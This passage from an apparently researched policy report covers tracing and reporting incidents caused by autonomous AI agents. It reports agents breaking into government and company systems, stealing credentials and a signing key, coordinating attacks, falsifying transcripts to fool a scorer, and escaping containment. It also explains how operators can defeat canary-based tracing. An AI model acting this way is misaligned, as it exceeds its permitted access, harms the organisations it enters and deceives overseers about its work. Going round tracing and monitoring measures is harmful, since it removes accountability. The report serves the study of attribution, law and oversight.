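0.25 × (0.80 / 0.05) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, up from 20%. Speed is therefore strong evidence of automation.

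To compare two possible owners, the investigator needs the ratio between the rates at which their agents are fast. For criminals and the company, that ratio is 0.80 / 0.80, or 1, so speed does not change the odds between them. The company accounts for 25% of the agent cases both before and after the investigator considers speed. Its share of all cases rises from 5% to 20%, but only because speed makes a human intruder less likely.

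The hostname helps identify the owner because some owners leave it more often than others. In the example, it appears in half of the 400 fast cases involving the company's own agents (200 cases) and in 1% of the 1,600 other fast cases (16 cases). When the hostname appears, the probability that the company was responsible therefore rises to 200 out of 216, or 93%. If other attackers routed their work through the company's servers more often, so that the hostname appeared in 10% of their cases, those 16 cases would become 160 and the probability would be only 56%.

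Nobody has reliable figures for any of these rates, so an investigator couldn't do this calculation with much confidence. Rid and Buchanan are wary of formal models in general and warn that "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight". The conclusion about speed doesn't depend on the exact numbers, so it still holds as long as different owners' agents work at about the same speed.

### Marking what an agent reads

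*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes a faster way to connect a victim's evidence with the records of the vendor, the company that hosts the model. The victim can see what the agent does but can't tell which account is behind it. The vendor can see the account and everything the model reads, but not what the agent does with the model's output.

Their method connects the two with a marker they call a canary. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive text where the agent will read it. This might be an unusual reference code in a message from customer support. The body notes when the agent read the text and asks vendors to search for it in their logs from a short period around that time. Each vendor returns a ranked list of matching sessions. The vendor can then warn or suspend the account, or identify the account's owner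 if the law requires it.

The text can be any passage, new or existing, that is long enough and unique within the period searched. Nobody had planned the match of 20 July, but it worked in much the same way because both companies had the stolen credentials, which were unique strings.

Chocron and colleagues consider two kinds of operator. An honest one doesn't try to remove the marker, so a simple code is enough. In tests, they recovered every code they had put into a conversation or into a server's response in a hacking task. The main risk is that the agent's software discards the code before the model sees it, for example while cleaning up a web page, so the authority has to put the code where the software will keep it.

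A malicious operator can have another program rewrite everything before it reaches the model, which would destroy the code. The authority therefore also uses features that are harder to remove, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a message or the layout of a page. Because each feature is common by itself, the authority secretly picks several from a long list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them.

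Chocron and colleagues tested this with synthetic conversations, archived web pages and fifteen hacking challenges. They planted five features each time and counted a session as a match if the vendor found at least four, or three in a conversation. "Rewording" means the operator paraphrases all incoming text, while "targeted rewriting" means it knows the full list of features and changes every one it finds.

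| Setting | Marked sessions found, no evasion | With rewording | With targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The method holds up well against rewording, but targeted rewriting nearly defeats it in conversations. A false-match rate of 10.6% would produce about 1,060 innocent matches for one guilty one if 10,000 sessions were reading web pages during the period searched. Stricter settings, with seven planted features of which the vendor had to find six, reduced the rate to 0.23%, or about 23 false matches, but the vendor then found only 76.7% of the marked pages. A list that short is useful to an investigator, but it doesn't justify suspending every account on it.

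Some of the detection rates may also be too high. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the detector had more text in which to find the features. Chocron and colleagues did not correct for this difference in length.

Evasion also makes an agent less useful to the attacker. An operator could refuse all text that contains too many features from the list, but because it does not know which ones the authority picked, it would also refuse much ordinary text. At the strict settings, it would have had to discard 46% of ordinary web pages and 84% of ordinary conversations. In separate hacking tests with more planted features, targeted rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%, and from 31% to 9%. An attacker could run more agents to make up for the failures, but each extra session would give the vendor another chance to find the marker.

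A malicious operator can avoid being traced this way by running an open-weight model on its own computers, because no vendor then has logs to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method. They argue that even sophisticated attackers want the best models, which vendors host, and the 2025 campaign supports this argument. But Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July attack on its own servers, partly to keep the evidence inside the company. An attacker could do the same to keep evidence from a vendor.

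The method also assumes that the vendor searches honestly. This is reasonable when the suspect is a customer, but in July OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so Hugging Face would have been asking it to look for evidence against itself. The search would also have had to cover OpenAI's internal tests, not just its customers' accounts. OpenAI did come forward, but a rule that relies on this would work least well with companies that are unwilling to disclose their own incidents.

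A single search is a moderate intrusion on privacy, because the vendor runs it and the authority does not see unrelated sessions. However, the vendor has to keep logs that link customers' accounts to what their agents read. The same technique could also identify people who have done nothing wrong. For example, a government could mark a page that criticises it and ask vendors to identify the customers whose agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues would restrict requests to authorised bodies, record each one for audit and have the vendor review it before acting. These safeguards depend on vendors being able to refuse a government's request, which they cannot do everywhere.

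They concede that existing methods are good enough for any single incident, as the July incident eventually showed. But they worry that agents will cause more incidents than investigators can reconstruct one at a time.

### Cryptographic identities

The five countries' joint guidance on agentic AI, issued in May 2026, favours giving agents cryptographic identities. These normally rely on a pair of keys. The operator keeps one key secret and registers the other, the public key, under its own name. Software signs the agent's requests with the secret key. Anyone who receives a request can check the signature against the public key and look up the operator, but cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key.

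Signing requests would work well for tracing ordinary mistakes by honest operators. If the agent that got around a block on the Australian Medicare website had signed its requests, the site's staff could have contacted OpenAI the same day, without having to plant a marker or ask a vendor to search its logs.

Signing requests would have been less reliable in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents' own software had been responsible for signing, the agents could have sent unsigned requests. OpenAI could have signed all traffic as it left its network, but that signature would have identified the sender only to the next machine. If that machine ran a cloud application that passed on the agents' commands, the application would have sent them under its own name or without any name.

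Operators also have to keep the secret key away from the agent. The July agents obtained a signing key for the package server and could then issue themselves administrator credentials that the server accepted. An agent could use its operator's key to sign anything in the operator's name, or use somebody else's key to make them appear responsible for its actions. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends credentials that expire quickly and close monitoring of machine accounts, which would limit the harm from a stolen key but not prevent it.

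Signatures are nearly useless for tracing a malicious operator, who can leave its agents' requests unsigned, register under a false name or steal a key. A website could try to keep unsigned agents out by refusing every unsigned request, but an agent can operate a browser much as a person does, so the site would have to make its human visitors identify themselves too.

That would reduce privacy more than any of the other proposals. Even without such a rule, an agent that signs everything reveals its owner to each website, including when the owner is reading about an illness or looking for a new job. Chocron and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that operators do not have to register in advance or identify themselves continuously. A compromise would be to give each site a different code that only the registrar can link to a name. Websites could then not track a person across sites,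 but the registrar would hold a very sensitive list.

### Operators' own logs

OpenAI already had the records it needed to trace the July attack, but it also needed a reason to search them and something to search for. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July, like Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign, contained no list of indicators. If Hugging Face had already found the storage account by then, it could have sent the account's name privately to the main AI developers and asked them to check their own tests. This would have taken very little effort and avoided publicly accusing a company that might have been another victim.

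Logs are only useful for tracing if they distinguish one agent from another. According to OpenAI, many of its research workloads shared one credential for the package server by design, so the server's record of that credential could not by itself show which agent had done what. OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new workloads in early July. Separate cryptographic identities would help even if no outsider saw them, because each log entry would belong to one agent and one test.

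A malicious operator can delete its logs or never keep any. If it uses a hosted model, the vendor still has logs, and it was vendor logs that exposed the 2025 campaign. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented machines leaves no vendor logs, searchable marker or signature. Investigators then have to rely on network addresses, tools and targets, and wait for the attacker to make a mistake.

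The privacy risk of keeping logs depends on whose logs they are and how long a company keeps them. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' first known use of the storage account and the match with Hugging Face, so a company that deleted its logs after a week would have lost the earliest records. Anthropic didn't find its January intrusion until August. A vendor that kept its customers' logs for seven months would hold a huge store of private mail, code and medical questions that would be worth stealing. But both of these incidents happened in the companies' own tests, whose records mostly contain fictional targets and made-up tasks, so developers can keep those records for years with little risk to anyone's privacy.

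## When an agent enters a government's systems

In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI, a private company, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it only to research spending on medicine. If American intelligence officers had broken into the site, Australia might have had a legal claim against the United States. International law treats these cases very differently, but the website's logs might look the same in both.

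### When a company's act counts as a state's

The main rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat many of the articles as binding customary law, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for an act only if the act counts as its own and breaks one of its international obligations. The table shows the main ways an act can count as the state's own.

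| Article | When the act counts as the state's | The agent on the Medicare site |
|---|---|---|
| 4, state organs | A ministry, army or other part of the state does it | OpenAI is a private company |
| 5, delegated authority | The law gives a company governmental powers, and it is using them | Looking up statistics is not a governmental power |
| 8, instruction, direction or control | Someone acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | No US official is known to have had any part in the task |
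| 11, later adoption | The state acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own | The US is not known to have done so |

Article 8 is hard to satisfy even when a government is heavily involved. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes the "effective control" test from the 1986 *Nicaragua* case. The International Court of Justice held that the US was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels did, even though it had helped to finance and equip them, choose their targets and plan their operations. A government contract with an AI company, or a shareholding in one, would therefore not be enough to meet the test.

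An uninstructed act by a company's agent normally falls outside Article 8 because no state asked for it. But according to the Commission's commentary, a state that effectively controls an operation remains responsible even if the people carrying it out ignore particular instructions. If an intelligence service directed a contractor's hacking operation against one ministry and the contractor's agent attacked a second ministry without instructions, the state could not easily deny responsibility for the second attack.

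To adopt an act as its own after the fact, a government must do more than approve of it. In 1980, the same court held that Iran had made the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran its own act, because its leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. A government would come closest to adopting an agent's intrusion if it took over the agent's access and kept using it.

### When the operator is a government

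Unlike OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Nayak and colleagues argue that under Article 4 a state organ's conduct is the state's, whether a human or a machine carried out the action. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs' conduct even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

The Commission wrote Article 7 with officials in mind, and no court is known to have applied it to software. But if one of the Institute's agents had entered a foreign ministry's systems during the July tests, Britain would have had trouble avoiding responsibility by saying that nobody had told the agent to do so.

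Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty rule for autonomous cyber weapons under which a state would escape responsibility if it could show that the weapon was under strong human control when deployed and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. This might be more lenient than Article 7, since it would excuse some uninstructed actions for which Article 7 seems to hold a state responsible.

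### Whether a breach of sovereignty requires intent

A state is responsible for an intrusion only if the intrusion counts as its act and also breaks an international obligation. The obvious candidate is the duty to respect other states' sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether this duty is a rule in its own right when applied to computer networks.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) treats sovereignty as a rule of international law that a cyber operation can break. A group of international lawyers wrote the manual at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre, and it is influential but not legally binding. The lawyers judged operations mainly by their effects, such as damage, lost functionality or interference with governmental functions. They could not agree on how small an effect could still count, and they did not consider spying unlawful in itself.

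OpenAI told Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, according to the notice quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. If a state had done this, the experts who wrote the manual might well have disagreed about whether it was a violation.

The positions that governments have published are further apart.

| State | Sovereignty as a separate rule | Due diligence as a binding duty |
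|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Yes, and another state's penetration of French systems can breach it | Yes |
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom (2018, 2021) | No specific rule beyond the ban on intervention | No specific rule established for cyberspace |
| United States (2020, 2021) | Not every unauthorised operation is unlawful | No general duty established |

Intent matters less here than in criminal law. Under the Commission's commentary, only the state's act matters, whatever the state intended, unless the particular obligation includes a mental element. States sometimes breach one another's sovereignty by accident. In 2007, about 170 Swiss soldiers got lost at night and wandered into Liechtenstein, and Switzerland apologised. On the French view, a state could also breach another's sovereignty if a government agency's AI agent accidentally broke into a foreign ministry's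 systems.

The ban on intervention is different because it concerns coercion, which means trying to force another state to change its choices on matters it is entitled to decide for itself. An agent looking for medical statistics isn't trying to change any government's policy. On the British view, the Medicare intrusion would therefore probably have been lawful under international law even if an American government agency had been running the agent.

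### The disputed duty of due diligence

A state may also have to stop harm that private actors cause from its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice inferred that Albania must have known about the mines and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid the mines.

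The *Trail Smelter* arbitration is closer to the AI cases because it concerned accidental harm by a private company. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941, the tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury from fumes in another state, and that Canada was responsible for the smelter's conduct.

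The *Tallinn Manual* applies due diligence to computer networks only when an operation affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences, and the home state knows or should have known about it. That state must then take feasible steps to stop the operation. The manual does not accept a general duty to monitor networks to prevent attacks.

Australia also published a cautious position in 2017, saying that a state should take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and can end it. A private company's intrusion may not be an internationally wrongful act, so even Australia's position might not have covered the Medicare case.

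Australia would have had a weak claim against the US under any of these versions. The effects were minor, the intrusion ended within hours, and no US official is known to have been aware of it at the time. OpenAI itself documented it only in August.

The claim would be stronger if a company told its government about an ongoing attack and the government did nothing. This gives governments an incentive not to require incident reports, because without them they are less likely to acquire the knowledge that triggers the duty. The "should have known" part of the test reduces this problem, particularly now that several companies have disclosed such incidents.

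### How Australia responded

Australia treated the intrusion mainly as a dispute with a company. In his opening statement at a press conference, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese attributed the intrusion to an OpenAI agent and announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The Directorate had contacted OpenAI's Australian staff on 16 September to learn more about what the model had done.

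Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He had also met President Trump in New York that week but declined to say whether he had raised the intrusion, according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*. The New Daily's *Albanese meets Trump after President rejects AI call* (2026) describes their conversation as warm, although Trump had just rejected calls for more protections against AI and Albanese wanted countries to agree on some. Australia's relations with large American technology companies were already tense over its ban on social media for under-16s, according to Cyprus Mail.

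Officials also worried about publicity. The head of cyber security at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, wrote that he would try to get OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Such an agreement would have given the government time to check the facts, but also influence over when other organisations learned of the risk.

The first official account was too reassuring when it treated the agents' visits to three other Australian sites as normal. According to a timeline Information Age compiled from documents tabled in parliament, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

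The government also considered criminal charges. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law, but HeadTopics compiles its articles partly with AI. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says only that it is unclear whether the breach was illegal.

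On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that one recommendation is for officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models engage in harmful conduct. A company would commit the offence by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, so prosecutors might not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. The government also plans an AI safety regulator that can impose penalties.

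An Australian parliamentary committee recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in the country only if they give its security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Rules like this make more sense for Australia than a claim against the US, since they don't depend on the US accepting a legal duty that it disputes.

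### The US government sites

State responsibility does not arise when an American company's agents probe American government websites, because the US is both the company's home state and the victim. The US can apply its own law to OpenAI.

FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* lists the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and American universities among the organisations whose sites agents infiltrated. It also paraphrases Albanese as saying that agents had wrongly accessed classified information in dozens of cases. That claim goes well beyond OpenAI's account, which describes the US government data as public.

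Less is known about how the affected agencies responded. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas and the voluntary guidance that three US agencies issued in October concern the companies' safety practices more generally. Albanese reacted more publicly than most American officials, calling the US cases further proof that countries need to rein in AI.

### How an accident could look like an attack

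In the Medicare case, OpenAI explained the intrusion before Services Australia had noticed it, so Australia never had to wonder whether a hostile state was responsible. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the intrusion without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Government staff still spent several days confirming the flaw and searching their logs for anything OpenAI had left out.

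Hugging Face found the intrusion days before it learned whose agents were responsible, which is the more dangerous order of events. A government in that position might see stolen credentials, traffic through other people's servers and a target that a spy would want. If the evidence pointed to a Chinese company during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials might not wait for the company to search its test records, and Chinese officials might react the same way to an American company.

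A denial would not help much, because a state that ordered an attack would usually deny it too. Russia, for example, denied responsibility for the NotPetya malware, which the US, Britain and Australia attributed to it. The attackers targeted Ukraine in 2017, but the malware spread to 65 countries and, according to Nayak and colleagues, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a foreign state ordered an intrusion. If innocent states always deny such accusations and guilty ones do so 95% of the time, a denial reduces the probability only to about 49%. Now suppose the company hands over records that match the victim's logs and show an agent choosing the target by itself. If this happens in 60% of accidents but a guilty state could fake such records in only 5% of attacks, the probability falls from 50% to about 8%. These figures are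 invented, but they show why records that the victim can check are much stronger evidence than a denial.

A notice sent before anyone makes an accusation is also more convincing than one sent afterwards, since a spy has little reason to report an undetected break-in. But if governments accepted such explanations too readily, a state could run a real operation through a company and blame an agent whenever it was caught. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that people could intentionally use agents to do what OpenAI's agents had done by accident.

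Acting on a mistaken attribution also has legal consequences. International law allows a state to respond to another state's wrongful act with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the other state comply. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures based on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If the intrusion turned out to be a company's accident, the victim could be the only state to have broken international law.

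### The US and China incident channel

The US and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. They had discussed the idea for three years. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at 2024 talks in Switzerland, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In May 2026, officials told the newspaper that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model had revived the idea of a channel.

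In a brief announcement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States and China agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, alongside a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The U.S. government calls the technology "super intelligence", while China's calls it AI. The White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

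In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China alert channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as still under development on 12 November.

The choice of threshold will matter a great deal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A case like Medicare would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

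The lower threshold is better for preventing a misunderstanding, because an intrusion can look hostile long before it does serious damage. But it would also produce far more warnings, which officials might start to ignore. One solution would be to use it only for government systems and critical infrastructure, where a mistake about who was responsible would be most dangerous.

Triolo also points out that each government first needs a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents, since it can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Washington couldn't have used the channel until August at the earliest, when OpenAI found the intrusion, and then only if OpenAI had told Washington about it.

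He expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning would have to include enough detail for the other side to find the agent in its own systems, but that detail could also reveal what the model can do or which flaw it used. A government that fears revealing this may send a warning too vague for its rival to check.

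## Who must be told, and how soon

The United States could warn China about a runaway agent only if an American company had first told the US government, and federal law does not clearly require companies to do so. The government has so far relied on asking companies to report. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, and the last three cover whom to tell. Existing laws set reporting deadlines mostly for deaths, enormous losses or ordinary hacking, so they fit the attack on Hugging Face poorly.

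### What counts as a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is a joint publication of the US standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cyber security agency (CISA). It uses "super intelligence" throughout to mean artificial intelligence, not machines cleverer than people. ExecutiveGov explains that a recent executive order directs agencies to use this term for AI in official communications.

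A control incident is a significant uninstructed action that breaches an explicit or implicit limit on the agent's task or its oversight. The UK AI Security Institute had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, and Anthropic had not told its model to avoid submitting forms, but these omissions do not exclude either case from the definition.

An action can count as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. In May, an OpenAI agent that couldn't open the files for a spreadsheet task tried to break into an internal server. That attempt would count if it was significant. The agencies do not define "significant" and leave severity scoring to future work, so for now the operator decides, although it may not want an incident on its record.

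NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, which an AI causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. The attack on Hugging Face was both. An agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by moving money without permission or operating a machine it should have left alone.

The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The relevant risk is loss of control, not harm. The British cases in July were control incidents under this definition because the agents had already gone beyond their task. They were near misses only in the everyday sense that a maintainer rejected the malicious code before it did any damage. A near miss as the agencies define it would be more like a technician finding an open internet connection on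 a test machine before any agent had used it.

### Hijacked agents

An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the definition leaves out hijacked agents.

This is reasonable because a hijacking has a human culprit, and ordinary guidance on cyber attacks already covers it. The remedies also differ. The operator of a hijacked agent has to protect what the agent reads, while the operator of an agent that acted without instruction may have to change the agent's limits or training.

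But finding out which of these has happened can take a long time. When Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, it did not know whose agents were responsible, let alone who had instructed them. The exclusion does little harm in voluntary guidance, but in a law with a reporting deadline, it could give a company an excuse to delay its report until it had ruled out a hijacking.

Some cases would also be mixed. For example, a planted message might tell a mail agent to download a file, and the agent might break into another server to get it, which the attacker didn't ask for. The document's wording allows for such cases because it rules out hijacked actions only as "the primary cause" of a control incident.

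Messages between agents raise a similar problem. In July, one agent paused its attack and resumed when another posted "GO". The second agent was neither the operator nor, presumably, an adversary, so the first agent's action counts as uninstructed. If an attacker had taken over the second agent, the same action would count as instructed.

### The five stages

The agencies arrange the practices in five stages. The table compares each stage with what happened at OpenAI, and draws on the document and the National Law Review's summary of it.

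| Stage | What the agencies ask for | OpenAI in June and July |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit what agents can reach and how they communicate, and expect them to find and exploit flaws | Agents shared a package server through which they could reach the internet |
| Detect | Monitor the model, its software, the host machine and the network | Software that scans the models' reasoning was not running on these tests |
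| Respond | Shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents | In June, staff let a test continue after tracing suspicious traffic to it |
| Recover | Check that containment works before restarting, for example by replaying the incident | Tests resumed two days after OpenAI took the server offline, and agents got out again the next day |
| Report | Tell affected parties, the government and the public | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

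The close match is unsurprising because the agencies wrote the practices three months after the attack. A better test will be whether the practices prevent a new kind of incident. At least one of them does not depend on predicting what an agent will do next. Under this practice, senior leaders should be satisfied with a run's level of risk before it starts or resumes, which would make it harder for a company to say later that nobody had decided to take the risk.

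The preparation stage also includes a channel for outsiders to report a suspected incident. Hugging Face might have used one in July if it had known which company to contact.

### The three reporting practices

Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties. According to the National Law Review, operators should notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. In July, this would have included Hugging Face and the customer whose application the agents took over on Modal's cloud. Operators should also give the affected parties' investigators a timeline and transcripts. The reason the agents attacked Hugging Face could be found in OpenAI's transcripts but not in Hugging Face's own logs.

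Practice 9 is to notify the government. Companies should first meet any legal duties to report to CISA or the police, and then voluntarily tell specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. These voluntary reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as list the systems it entered.

Practice 10 is to inform the public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should share details, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". A cautious lawyer could interpret that phrase as allowing a delay of several months.

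None of this is mandatory, but the National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. A company that ignores the practices may therefore have to explain why in court.

### The binding rules

Laws about AI require the company that developed the model to report incidents, while older laws on cyber security and privacy give that duty to the organisation whose systems or data an intruder reached.

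| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency services office, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | In force since January 2026 |
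| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | A similar "critical safety incident" | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | An office in the state's financial services department | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty in force since August 2025 |
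| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | A serious incident, including a serious cyber security breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office | Voluntary to join |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Organisations in 16 sectors | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Awaiting final publication in November |
| US defence contracts | Cleared contractors | A cyber incident | 72 hours | Department of War | In force |
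| US securities rules | Listed companies | A material cyber incident | 4 business days after finding it material | Securities and Exchange Commission, in a public filing | In force |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data | A breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority | In force |

SB 53 is the only state law in the table that already applied to AI developers in July. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

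- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

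A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The EU AI Act also defines an incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

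The critical-infrastructure rule is the broadest of these measures. CISA estimates that it would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). Congress passed the law behind it, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, in 2022. CISA missed its latest target of September 2026 for the final rule, which was still under White House review on 11 November (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026).

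Defence contractors' and listed companies' existing reporting duties will continue alongside CISA's proposed rule, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. A large listed defence contractor could therefore have to file three federal reports about one break-in, on different schedules, even if another company's agent caused it. The proposed rule would reduce this burden where CISA has an agreement to share information with the other agency.

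### The July attack under each definition

The next table includes the New York law and the critical-infrastructure rule as if both had been in force in July. In it, OpenAI's deadlines run from 20 July, when the company concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and Hugging Face's run from 13 July, when it shut the agents out.

| Definition | Would the attack have required a report? | From whom | By when |
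|---|---|---|---|
| Control incident (October practices) | It fits, but reporting is voluntary | OpenAI | No legal deadline |
| Near miss (October practices) | No, because it became an incident | | |
| Critical safety incident (California) | Probably not, unless the deception clause applies | OpenAI | 4 August |
| Critical safety incident (New York) | Probably not, for the same reason | OpenAI | 23 July |
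| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Doubtful | OpenAI | Without undue delay |
| Serious cyber security breach (EU code) | Probably, for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 25 July |
| Substantial cyber incident (CIRCIA) | Probably, if Hugging Face is large enough | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| Cyber incident (US defence contracts) | Only if it affected protected defence information or systems | The contractor concerned | 72 hours after discovery |
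| Material cyber incident (US securities rules) | No, since neither company was listed | | |
| Personal data breach (GDPR) | Only if it exposed personal data covered by EU law | Hugging Face | 16 July |

The attack fits the voluntary definition best and fits California's law surprisingly poorly. Nobody died or suffered a known injury, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so only the law's clause on deception could apply. Some agents did try to falsify their transcripts, and the law's exception for tests might not cover this because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from people. A court would have to decide whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", and then whether the deception showed a materially higher risk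 of catastrophe, and OpenAI could reasonably answer no to both questions.

The thresholds also produce odd results. California would require a report if an agent escaped its developer's control and caused one person to break an arm, but might not require one if it wiped a company's databases and caused $900 million in damage.

New York's legislature first passed a broader definition, in June 2025. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later brought the Act closer to California's. The earlier wording would have fit the July attack much better because it was based on what the model did, though lawyers could still have disputed whether the attack gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk.

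The EU code, which OpenAI signed, comes closest to requiring the company to report the attack. But the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never planned to release the model behind about 95% of the agents. Any duty to report would probably have depended on the other 5%, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption gives companies a strong reason to do their riskiest tests on unreleased models.

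Under the critical-infrastructure rule, OpenAI might have had to report as a victim of its own agents. On 5 July, its staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of an internal server. If that counted as a substantial incident "without lawful authority", and if the rule covered OpenAI, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that its own software, running in its own test, is not an intruder, and the rule was probably not written with this case in mind.

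None of the AI laws in the table requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent has broken into. The reports go to a government office, and the affected organisation depends on somebody passing them on. Its own reporting duties do not solve this problem, because their deadlines usually start when it discovers the incident. When OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare website, the agency that runs the site did not notice until OpenAI wrote to it.

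### How long notification took

The table gives the known delays in six cases. They have different endpoints, because companies have not published the same dates for each case.

| Case | Delay | From | To |
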